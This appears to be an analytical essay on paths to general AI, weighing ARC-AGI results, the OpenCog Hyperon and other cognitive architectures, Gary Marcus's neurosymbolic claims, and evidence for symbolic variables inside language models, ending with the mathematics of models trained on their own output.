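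AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. Case and Danger compare the score with those of the top three entries of 2025, but those entries were tested on private puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public set while designing a system. The score still shows that program search with no learned component can solve some puzzles that most AI systems could not solve in early 2025.

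Combining AlexNot with NVARC gave 31.53% on the Kaggle competition leaderboard, which Case and Danger present as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. The result suggests that the two systems solve different puzzles, because adding AlexNot would not help if it could solve only puzzles that NVARC already solved. Their individual scores are about 24% and 13%, so together they could solve between 24% of the puzzles, if their successes overlapped completely, and 37%, if they did not overlap at all.

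The size of the gain is less certain, because NVARC's 24.03% comes from the private set of the 2025 competition, not from the leaderboard that produced the combined score. The result also does not show that the second system had to be symbolic, because two different neural systems can make up for each other's failures, as the two kinds of network inside NVARC were meant to do. In the 2026 competition, a single network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

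An ensemble is also a very loose hybrid. It merges the answers of systems that worked separately, so the network does not learn from the programs or guide the search. The result supports keeping both kinds of solver available, but it provides little evidence for or against Chollet's proposal, in which the network guides the search.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a set of actions, but no instructions or stated goal. To score 100%, a system has to complete every level of every game in no more actions than a typical person needed on a first attempt. This version is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier ones, because the number of actions measures how much experience of the game a system needed.

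Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts to find out why. Most often, a model identified what an action did, such as rotating an object, but did not work out how to use it to reach the goal. Models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, including Tetris and Frogger. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions using a false theory that a click teleported its character. The theory happened to work on that level, but the model kept a version of it on the next and never recovered.

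These failures looked like good evidence for the first premise, since the models seemed unable to build and correct an explicit account of something new. Within months, general-purpose models had largely overcome these failures. The table gives scores on hidden games for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between actions.

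| Model, in order of release | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness makes a large difference, but it cannot explain the whole rise. With the Standard harness alone, the best score went from under 1% in March to 81.2% in November.

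Explicit programs did help weaker models. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, a harness that makes a language model write each game's rules as a program. The system compares the program's predictions with what has happened in the game, corrects the program, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games. It had scored 13.3% on the same games with the official harness and 38.3% with one that preserved its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

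The comparison somewhat overstates Schema's gain, because Schema replayed any game on which it scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Still, a gain of 57 points is too large to dismiss, and it is the best evidence from ARC that writing and testing explicit models helps a system learn something new. By September, GPT-6 Astra no longer needed a harness that required such programs, although the notes it wrote for itself amounted to symbolic models of the games.

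Competition entries on limited hardware show the same advantage. Tufa Labs won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in June with a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python, while the second- and third-placed entries only chose actions. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team's hand-crafted tools worsened results and that letting the model improvise its own code worked better. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

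### What remains of the case for program search

General-purpose language models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, although nobody designed a grid language or a search procedure for them. Judged by these scores, a strong version of Chollet's argument was wrong. It held that scaling up learned networks would not solve such tasks and that they would require a different kind of system, built around program search.

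Chollet's supporters can reply that these models succeed because they now do something like program search. ARC Prize suggested in 2025 that a chain of written reasoning can be understood as a program in ordinary language, which the model extends and revises as it works. In October 2026 it described frontier systems as "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic". This view has some support, since the models improved greatly once they could reason at length before answering. But if all written reasoning counts as a program, then any success by a reasoning model confirms the theory, and the theory no longer gives anyone a reason to build a separate system for program search. Sutton could also cite these results in support of his view, because the models learned to reason this way through training that used more computing power.

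The evidence supports a more modest claim, that writing and testing programs helps a system learn a new task. Schema, Tufa Labs and Frieder all used this approach successfully, but in each case a general language model wrote the programs and the symbolic component was an ordinary programming language. These results support letting a capable model run code much more than they support specialised program search of the kind DreamCoder used.

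Chollet's claim about efficiency is harder to settle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the organisation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could finish the games, and that Astra's results contradicted this. Measured by actions, the best models now learn a new game as efficiently as people do. But that count starts when the game begins, whereas Chollet's formula also includes what a system knew beforehand. Astra had trained on a vast amount of text and code, and its full run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the game, and nobody has found a fair way to compare that experience with a model's training.

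Systems with little prior training remain far behind. AlexNot uses no training data and solves about one in eight public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch solves about one in three on the competition leaderboard. If Ndea's method produced a system that learned as well as Astra from a small fraction of the data, that would support Chollet's view of what networks lack. ARC-AGI-3 could not fully test the next ability in his programme, because its games have fixed rules and goals that the player only has to discover. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

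## Architectures designed from the start to be general

On ARC-AGI-3, explicit programs helped when a general language model wrote them. Researchers who build cognitive architectures instead begin by listing what a mind has to do, such as remember, reason, learn skills and decide what to attend to. They then design a system whose components do these jobs and share a memory. They hope the combination will be general, which is the third premise of the route to a singularity. One such project, Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon, also includes a plan for getting from general intelligence to superintelligence.

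### Cyc and hand-built knowledge

Cyc is the longest test of how much an AI system can do with knowledge written by people. Doug Lenat began it in 1984 and planned for about ten years of work. His staff would enter common sense by hand until Cyc knew enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Cyc now holds about a hundred times that many axioms, though this count includes simple facts as well as rules. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu estimated that it had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million in total.

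Cyc never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. Lenat's company, Cycorp, found some customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc helped medical researchers search patient records. Meanwhile, language models learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text that nobody had translated into logic. This is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand as a route to general intelligence, but explicit knowledge could still be useful to a system that gets it another way.

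Lenat and Gary Marcus proposed such a way in July 2023, a month before Lenat died. Their paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have and suggests joining Cyc to language models. The models would translate text into Cyc's logical language and propose new facts, so people would have less to enter by hand. Cyc would check the models' statements and derive unstated consequences for them to train on. For instance, if a model wrote that a man had phoned his daughter a year before she was born, Cyc could find the contradiction and list the reasoning steps that revealed it.

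Belle and Marcus still think that ideas from Cyc could be pivotal in making language models trustworthy. But Lenat and Marcus presented a plan without an experiment, and the plan depends on translating English into logic correctly, which was the weak step in Logic-LM.

### Soar and NARS

Other designers concentrated on how a mind works instead of what it knows. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, repeats a short cycle in which rules propose actions and the system picks one. If the rules do not settle the choice, Soar treats the deadlock as a new problem to solve. It then saves the solution as a new rule, so the same deadlock does not happen again.

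Pei Wang designed NARS on the assumption that a system never has enough knowledge or time. NARS therefore attaches two numbers to each belief, a frequency and a confidence. If nine of the ten ravens it has observed were black, the belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 9/10 and, with the usual settings, a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. If 90 of 100 were black, the frequency is the same but the confidence is 100/101, or 0.99, so one more raven changes the belief less.

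Researchers have used Soar to control simulated pilots and robots, among other things. After decades of work, however, neither system can do anything close to the full range of tasks that people can.

### The parts of Hyperon

Wang and Goertzel worked together on Novamente, one of Hyperon's ancestors. The line began with Webmind in the late 1990s and continued with Novamente and then OpenCog, which became open source in 2008. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team decided to rebuild OpenCog almost from scratch because it was hard to use and did not scale well. Goertzel did not want to repeat Cyc because he thought it absurd to encode by hand everything that human-like thought requires, so he wants Hyperon to learn most of its knowledge. People write the first versions of its thinking procedures, and the system is supposed to learn the details and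 eventually improve the procedures.

Hyperon's shared memory is the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. A link in an ordinary network joins two nodes, but an Atomspace link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. For example, "Fritz is a frog" can be stored as a link between two nodes, and "Anna doubts that Fritz is a frog" as a link between Anna and that first link. Nodes and links are both called Atoms, and they can carry labels such as a type or a probability.

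The system also stores programs as Atoms. The team created a programming language for this, MeTTa, whose basic operation is to search the Atomspace for anything that fits a pattern with blanks in it. Alexey Potapov, one of its main developers, argues that a system written in Python could not reason about its own procedures in this way, because the Python code would be outside its store of knowledge.

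Potapov also uses chess to explain why the components need a common memory. A language model can pass a game to a specialised chess program. But if someone asks it to play on two boards and always move the same type of piece on both, it has to coordinate the games at every turn, which requires access to the positions and to the program's reasoning. The model does not have that access if it is connected to the program only through text messages.

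### A question about a frog

Suppose the Atomspace contains four statements, adapted from an example in the paper:

1. Fritz croaks.
2. Fritz eats flies.
3. Something is a frog if it croaks and eats flies.
4. Something is green if it is a frog.

Someone asks which animal is green. MeTTa looks for a statement that fits "x is green" and finds the fourth, so it replaces the question with "x is a frog". It uses the third statement to turn this into "x croaks and x eats flies". MeTTa then searches for something that croaks, finds Fritz, and replaces x with Fritz everywhere. The second statement confirms that Fritz eats flies, so the answer is Fritz.

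Most real knowledge is less certain, and Hyperon handles it with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Suppose 80% of croaking animals are frogs and 90% of frogs are green. Green frogs then make up 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of croaking animals. PLN must also estimate how many of the other 20% of croaking animals are green. If 20% of all animals are frogs and 30% of all animals are green, then 18 in every 100 animals are green frogs. That leaves 12 green animals among the 80 that are not frogs, or 15%. The estimate for croaking animals is therefore 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 75%. This calculation assumes that croaking frogs are green as often as other frogs, and that croaking animals that are not frogs are green as often as other animals that are not frogs.

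A large Atomspace would hold millions of statements that have nothing to do with frogs. Hyperon's attention system gives each Atom a short-term and a long-term importance, treated as two artificial currencies. Importance spreads between Atoms according to how useful they are for the system's current goals. Atoms with enough short-term importance form the system's working memory, and the reasoning process can concentrate on them.

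Suppose someone asks whether Sam is green. MeTTa reduces this to whether Sam croaks and eats flies, finds nothing about Sam, and returns that condition unanswered instead of concluding that Sam is not green. In Goertzel's design, other processes can then help. If the system has labelled recordings of animals, evolutionary learning can repeatedly vary and combine candidate programs, keeping the best, to look for one that recognises croaking. A neural network can also recognise croaking, once the system has learned which patterns of activity in the network correspond to the Atom for "croaks". The system adds either result to the Atomspace and continues reasoning.

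Goertzel calls this cooperation cognitive synergy. Reasoning about past attempts can also guide the search for a program, and a newly formed concept can shorten a long chain of reasoning. Soar also treats a deadlock as a separate problem to solve, but Hyperon can pass the problem to a different kind of learning. Goertzel and colleagues present tables of which process should help which. They say they suspect these exchanges are critical for advanced AGI, but don't claim to have measured their effects.

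Hyperon's developers say that deciding which inference to make next is the biggest challenge for PLN and every other logical system. The number of possible chains of inference multiplies with every step, as it does in program synthesis. They propose to start with easy problems, find the sequences of steps that worked, generalise from them, and apply the results to slightly harder problems. AlphaProof has since shown that a system can learn to guide its reasoning through practice, but it used a neural network and an enormous amount of computing power. Hyperon's developers still have to show that their own methods can do this with a reasonable amount of computing power.

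### Code that can rewrite itself

MeTTa programs consist of Atoms and can add or remove Atoms, so a program can replace its own rules, including those it reasons with. Goertzel bases his argument for superintelligence on this ability. People cannot inspect their own brains in detail or redesign how they think, he argues, but a human-level Hyperon could analyse everything it knows and rewrite all its thinking procedures. Understanding itself slightly better would make it slightly more intelligent, which would help it understand itself better still. He and his colleagues consider superintelligence a "near-inevitability" if Hyperon reaches the human level.

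They also sketch a design called GOLEM, which might let such a system change itself with less risk. One program acts in the world while a second searches for better versions of the first. The second tests each new version before installing it and can restore the old one if something goes wrong.

Nil Geisweiller, the lead developer of PLN, has a stricter ideal in mind, the Gödel machine proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are likely to be long, so they are very hard to find. Geisweiller suggests starting with small changes, such as adjusting a single setting, and hopes that skill at reasoning about ordinary problems will carry over to proofs about the system's own code. He says how far it will carry over "remains to be seen".

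The argument gives too much weight to the ability to edit code. Language-model agents already rewrite large Python programs, including the software that runs them, without any special language. Both they and Hyperon need a good way to choose the changes. MeTTa might help by making code easier to reason about, but only code represented in the Atomspace. Hyperon treats a neural network as a "grounded" Atom, so MeTTa can run the network but cannot inspect how it works, as it could with a MeTTa program. The parts that learned from the most data would therefore be the hardest for the system to analyze and improve.

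A flexible language can also make changes riskier. Adam Vandervorst, another developer, describes a programmer who used the comma in MeTTa to mean a pair. When the team later gave the comma a special meaning in searches, the programmer's code stopped working. A system that rewrote its own basic operations would have to foresee such side effects throughout its memory.

### Goertzel's forecast

On March 1, 2024, Goertzel told the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City that human-level AI could be three to eight years away. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reported that superintelligence might follow very soon after. The NESS (2024), a sceptics' society, described the forecast as a superintelligent AGI within three to eight years. The two versions differ little if human-level AI improves itself as fast as Goertzel expects. The forecast period,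 March 2027 to March 2032, has not begun, so it is too early to say whether the forecast was right.

Later in 2024, TechRadar reported a narrower range of three to five years for human-level AI, or 2027 to 2029. This fits the date of around 2029 that Goertzel gave in Shapira's interview, where he said that progress was close to the path Ray Kurzweil had predicted from growth in computing power. A correct forecast would therefore not by itself show that Hyperon works. If a company built human-level AI in 2029 by enlarging a language model, Goertzel would be right about the date even though his design had played no part.

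### The evidence so far

Hyperon appears to have no published scores on ARC-AGI, olympiad mathematics or any other standard test of general ability. The 2023 paper says that the early system lacked many abilities of an ordinary one-year-old child, and it mentions small prototypes that played Pong and controlled simple characters in Minecraft. The developers have since worked on speed. The Hyperon forum describes an engine called MORK that processes the Atomspace in a computer's main memory, and Goertzel said in an ASI Alliance announcement that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now "extremely fast and scalable". The added speed removes one of OpenCog's main faults but is not evidence of general intelligence.

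In summer 2026, after the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, Goertzel wrote that his team did not yet have a set of tests to measure progress towards general intelligence. Without one, nobody can tell whether Hyperon becomes more capable with more data and computing power. Language models attracted huge investment partly because researchers could measure such gains in small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

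Goertzel and his colleagues reply that neural networks also looked unpromising until they had enough data and hardware, and that other old methods may work too once they have enough of both. This is possible, and Hyperon has had far fewer resources than the leading laboratories. But many old methods stayed weak for other reasons, and only results can show whether a lack of resources is what has held back Hyperon's methods. Goertzel wondered in the 1990s whether his early systems failed because they were too small or because the approach was wrong.

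Integrating the components is a further obstacle. Goertzel says that making a component work at full scale always takes a lot of adjustment, and that adjusting dozens at once would be intractable. To separate the effects of three new mechanisms, he proposes testing every combination, which requires eight versions of the system. Ten mechanisms would require 1,024 versions, and 20 would require more than a million. His team therefore plans to add mechanisms one at a time.

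Goertzel acknowledges that general intelligence might emerge only when all the parts are present, so that 20 mechanisms work far better than any 19. Tests along the way could then reject parts that the finished system needs. He answers that a good component should improve at least some measurements as soon as it is added. Slow, careful reasoning, for example, should help with hard problems even if it makes quick reactions worse. If he is right, researchers can find out early whether their approach is promising. Otherwise, poor results will be hard to interpret, because the missing parts could always be the reason.

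General-purpose models have also made much of the original case for Hyperon out of date. The 2023 paper described language models as poor at formal reasoning and many-step mathematics, and proposed that a language model handle common sense while PLN handled the logic and an algebra program did the calculations. Three years later, without any contribution from Hyperon, a mathematician at Anthropic has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture, and GPT-6 Astra, by the AGI Society's own account, has an almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the right adapter.

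Hyperon's developers correctly identified some weaknesses of language models, particularly the lack of a lasting memory that a model can revise. They built their current system, OmegaClaw, in response to both these weaknesses and the models' progress. It puts a language model in a loop with an Atomspace, which stores its memories and supports reasoning about them. The team wants to move control gradually from the language model to the Atomspace. Hyperon was supposed to surpass language models, but the plan currently relies on them to read Goertzel's papers and write the code for the missing components.

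OmegaClaw also makes a fair test of Hyperon's design possible. The developers could give the same tasks to the language model alone, to the model with an ordinary database for its memories, and to the full system, each with the same amount of computation. Trinh and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaGeometry similarly, and Goertzel lists matched comparisons among the evidence he would accept. If the full system clearly won on unfamiliar tasks, that result would be the first good evidence that Hyperon's design adds something that a capable language model lacks.

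## Whether today's leading models are already hybrids

Hyperon's developers have put a language model inside a system with a symbolic memory. OpenAI and Anthropic started with language models and added code interpreters, files for notes and other conventional software. Gary Marcus argues that the resulting systems are already neurosymbolic and that their success vindicates him. Supporters of general learning methods can reply that the models learned to use these tools in training, as Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* would predict. Both descriptions can be true of the same system, so the dispute is largely about what "hybrid" means.

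### Marcus's claims of vindication

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argued that a language model that uses OpenAI's code interpreter is neurosymbolic by definition. The interpreter lets the model write a Python program, run it and use the result, and Python is a symbolic component because it follows instructions exactly. In one of Marcus's informal tests, ChatGPT, apparently without the interpreter, produced a crossword grid containing the non-word "RCRCT". OpenAI's o3 quickly built correct grids by writing code.

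Marcus also pointed to Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in July 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, extra training brought diminishing gains, while access to tools raised the score sharply. He saw this as a defeat for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2018 had likened adding symbols to networks to attaching electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car.

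The claims grew in 2026. After the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked, Marcus described its central file, which had 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, as classical symbolic AI in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. In a post that May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code and called the product's success "complete vindication".

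These counts show that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional software. But Marcus also wrote that it "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." To support that, he would need to compare the same model with and without the software, or different models with the same software, and he did neither. Almost every computer program consists of branching rules, and even GPT-2, his example of a pure language model, needed a program to feed its output back into it one piece at a time.

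Marcus is more cautious in his academic paper with Belle. In a footnote, they leave open whether adding a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic in quite the same way as adding a logic solver does.

### What GPT-6 Astra wrote down

GPT-6 Astra gave Marcus a better example because the model itself produced the symbols. In 2025 he had written that AI still lacked, among other things, a proper way to build symbolic models of the world on the fly. François Chollet's summary of Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, recorded in the AI newsletter Latent Space, praised almost exactly that ability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

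The evidence comes from notes that Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, and each colour has a number. ARC Prize published this plan from Astra's notes:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

It means that the model should lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1. The "8" refers to the same mechanism throughout, while its length changes from 3 to 1. A variable in a program works the same way, and Marcus said in 2001 that common kinds of network lacked variables. Another note recorded the coordinates of the control for each operation, such as `rotate=(49,18)` for the control that rotates something. With both notes, the model could turn its plan into moves.

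ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information. ARC Prize calls the notation an algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language.

Astra did write real programs when it had somewhere to run them. In PRO-LONG, a separate harness with a code sandbox, it built a different set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another that modelled the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness forces a model to work in much the same way.

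Astra also needed few actions to learn the games. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The people had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so they had to keep a model of the game in their heads.

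Nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra acquired these habits. The company may have trained a larger model for longer, or it may have used many puzzles that programs had generated or checked. In the second case, symbolic components would have supplied some of what the model learned from, as a grammar generator did for Lake and Baroni's transformer. Marcus complained about the lack of information and called his own verdict "VERY tentative". For him the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expected it to work best where a system can check its answers.

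### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where it had only its saved notes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. The difference seems to offer a way to measure how much the written symbols contributed. But those two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

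| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the adapter added 36 points. One might conclude that the explicit notes accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement and hidden processing of some other kind accounted for the rest.

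The bottom row makes that doubtful. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score by more than 61 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this run beat the best Standard result by 34 points. Most of the gain at that setting probably came from keeping the conversation, including what Astra had already seen, done and written. Other systems have also benefited from a full record. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 ARC Prize paper competition by letting a model use code to search its complete history of a game.

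The score depends on the number of actions, so a model that forgets what a button does and has to rediscover it loses points, even if it works out the rule correctly both times. In the 167 cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) with the adapter, which fits the idea that the Standard harness made it repeat work.

Hidden reasoning may be symbolic too. ARC Prize could not see Astra's, but it may have used the same shorthand as Astra's notes. Oddly, in the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high on "none" as on "low". The model might have done more of its thinking in visible notes when it could not think privately, or the difference might be chance variation between runs.

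The Standard scores show that the model also improved. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the same harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. With only the model changed, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effect of the new model with that of the adapter.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the notation, because neither harness removed it. Researchers could let Astra keep its conversation but make it write in ordinary prose, and see whether its score fell. They could also change one symbol in a note, such as `shorten8` to `shorten10`. If Astra's next moves changed to match, the symbols would be guiding its play rather than just describing it.

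### Variables inside a network

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on the internal activity of Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, using a simple pattern task. The prompt contains two complete examples and one incomplete one, such as "sun box sun", "pen leaf pen" and "cup road". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "cup". If the examples had been "sun box box" and "pen leaf leaf", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "road". The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Marcus and colleagues used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

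Llama3-70B got 95% of these problems right. Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select earlier words and pass on information about them:

1. In the early layers, heads at the third word of each example find the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly the position of the match, which marks the word as an A or a B.
2. In the middle layers, other heads use these marks to predict that an A should come next.
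3. In the later layers, a third group finds the word that fills the A role in the unfinished example, and retrieves "cup".

To check that the marks affected the answer, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. In "sun box sun" the last word is an A, and in "box sun sun" it is a B. They copied the activity of the early heads at that word from one prompt into the other. This pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern, which showed that the heads carried more than the word "sun". Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Disabling the least relevant heads in the same layers had the same effect only when almost all of them were removed.

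The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the activity that marked a word as an A also contained traces of the word itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The traces might also help explain why models solve one version of a question and fail a close variant. But the experiment covers only one simple task, and the copying tests used just 20 prompts.

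Both sides can cite the result as evidence. It contradicts the claim, which Yang and colleagues attribute to Marcus's 2001 book, that a network needs built-in mechanisms for processing symbols. It also supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that systematic thought requires symbol processing at some level, since the network apparently succeeded by learning to process symbols.

In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns. They measured the average difference in a network's activity between A and B words, then used it to switch a word's role from A to B without changing the word itself. The "flip rate" is how often the network then gave the answer for the opposite pattern. A high rate means the network represents the role separately from the word and uses it to choose an answer.

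Varied training data raised the flip rate:

| What the researchers varied | Least varied | Most varied |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (200 or 100,000) | near 0% | 100% |
| Different words (50 or 500) | 0% | close to 100% |
| Different patterns (2 or 10), with 100 words | 5% | 95% |
| Share of words that only ever had one role (all or none) | near 0% | 98% |

The last row resembles the SCAN experiment, in which "jump" appeared in only one context. When every word had a fixed role, the networks still answered familiar kinds of problem almost perfectly, because they could learn which words were As and which were Bs. When Li and Webb swapped the roles, networks with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed. Networks with larger vocabularies handled the swap, even though their training words had fixed roles too.

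The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help with symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or higher. A plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps. Their standard model had the same design as the small version of GPT-2, so even a model with the architecture of Marcus's "pure" language model can develop variables if its training data require them.

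These small models reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages, and they applied the rule to the new words differently. We also don't know how the plain network represents roles. Still, the result agrees with Lake and Baroni's finding that varied training can make an ordinary network behave systematically, and it adds evidence about what changes inside the network.

### Three definitions of a hybrid

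Under the narrowest definition, a hybrid has a *separate symbolic module* that people designed to do part of the reasoning. A broader definition also includes systems whose learned component can use an *external tool*, such as Python. The broadest definition is based on *function* and includes any system with a part that represents and manipulates symbols, whether people built that part or training produced it. Zenil and colleagues also define symbolic model synthesis by function.

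| System | Separate module | External tool | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra with a code sandbox | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter | No | Only if a harness counts | Yes |
| Llama3-70B on the pattern task | No | No | Yes |
| Li and Webb's plain network | No | No | Yes, after varied training |

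Marcus moves between these definitions. His 2025 argument relied on external tools, and his praise for Astra relied on what its notes do. He was already calling for networks and symbolic systems to work together in 2018, so it would be unfair to say that he changed his position only after language models succeeded. But in his 2025 essay he also doubted that adding code interpreters to language models would lead to AGI, and he called for much closer integration. He suggested that keeping language models at the core might be a mistake, and both Astra and Claude Code have one there.

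Under the broadest definition of a hybrid, almost no result could disprove the claim that AGI requires one. Chollet's theory likewise becomes impossible to disprove if all written reasoning counts as a program. If a language model with no tools became generally intelligent, researchers would probably find something like variables inside it, and supporters of the claim could call it a hybrid. If the model failed, they could say that it lacked symbols. Even Sutton, who wants networks to find their own abstractions, could accept the claim in this form.

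### What each definition predicts

Each version of the hybrid claim conflicts in some way with pure scaling, the view that more data and computing power will produce the missing abilities without hand-built components.

If AGI requires a separate module, general models should remain worse at unfamiliar symbolic problems than systems with a built-in solver, even as the models grow. Belle and Marcus come close to predicting this when they suggest that a logical solver distinct from the language model is "unavoidable". The evidence so far is against this prediction. Language models won olympiad gold without Lean, and ARC Prize reports near-perfect scores for Astra in a harness that, unlike PRO-LONG, gave it no sandbox for code. A separate module still has a clear advantage when people need a guarantee, because Lean's kernel checks long proofs as reliably as short ones.

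The external-tool version predicts that taking away code execution will always hurt, however good the model becomes. In ARC-AGI-3, the advantage of code has shrunk. Schema's explicit programs helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal on the public games, but Astra did so well on the hidden games without them that there was almost no room for improvement. Long exact calculations are a better test. A network might learn to multiply two 1,000-digit numbers by writing out every step, but Python would do it faster and with fewer chances of error. A supporter of scaling could agree and expect models to learn when to use Python, so lasting benefits from tools would refute only the extreme view that networks should do everything themselves.

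The functional version can be tested if researchers define a symbol in advance and measure symbols separately from task success. It then predicts that a network able to handle familiar words in unfamiliar roles will contain variable-like states, and that disrupting those states will make it fail. The pure scaling hypothesis predicts better scores but does not specify a mechanism. Llama3-70B passed a test of this kind. Outsiders cannot run the same test on Astra because they cannot access its internal activity. Even if Astra passed, the result would not give developers a reason to build a symbolic component, since ordinary training would already have produced one.

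## How a self-improving system can tell that it has improved

The fourth premise is that a general system can improve the design of AI. To do that, it has to distinguish improvements from changes that have no effect or do harm. A language model can propose thousands of changes to its code or training data in a day, so the difficulty is choosing among them. Zenil and colleagues base their case against a near singularity on this problem. They begin with the simplest kind of loop, in which a model writes its successor's training data.

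### Training on one's own output

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, but a model gives heads a probability of only 70%. The model generates a large number of imaginary tosses, and a successor trains on them. For each toss, the successor's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up. If Q stands for the old model's probabilities and R for the successor's, the average loss is:

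H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and the successor cannot change it. KL(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R is from Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when R equals Q. A successor that copies the 70% has a loss of 0.88 bits per toss. A successor that arrived at the correct 90% would have a loss of 1.10 bits, and further training would push it back to 70%. The loss is therefore lowest when the successor copies the old model exactly, including its mistake.

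In practice the successor learns from a limited number of examples, so the copy is inexact. Zenil and colleagues measure a model's diversity by the chance that two of its outputs differ. If each successor adopts the frequencies in N examples from its predecessor, it loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With N = 100, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰). With N = 10,000, about 99% is left after the same number of generations.

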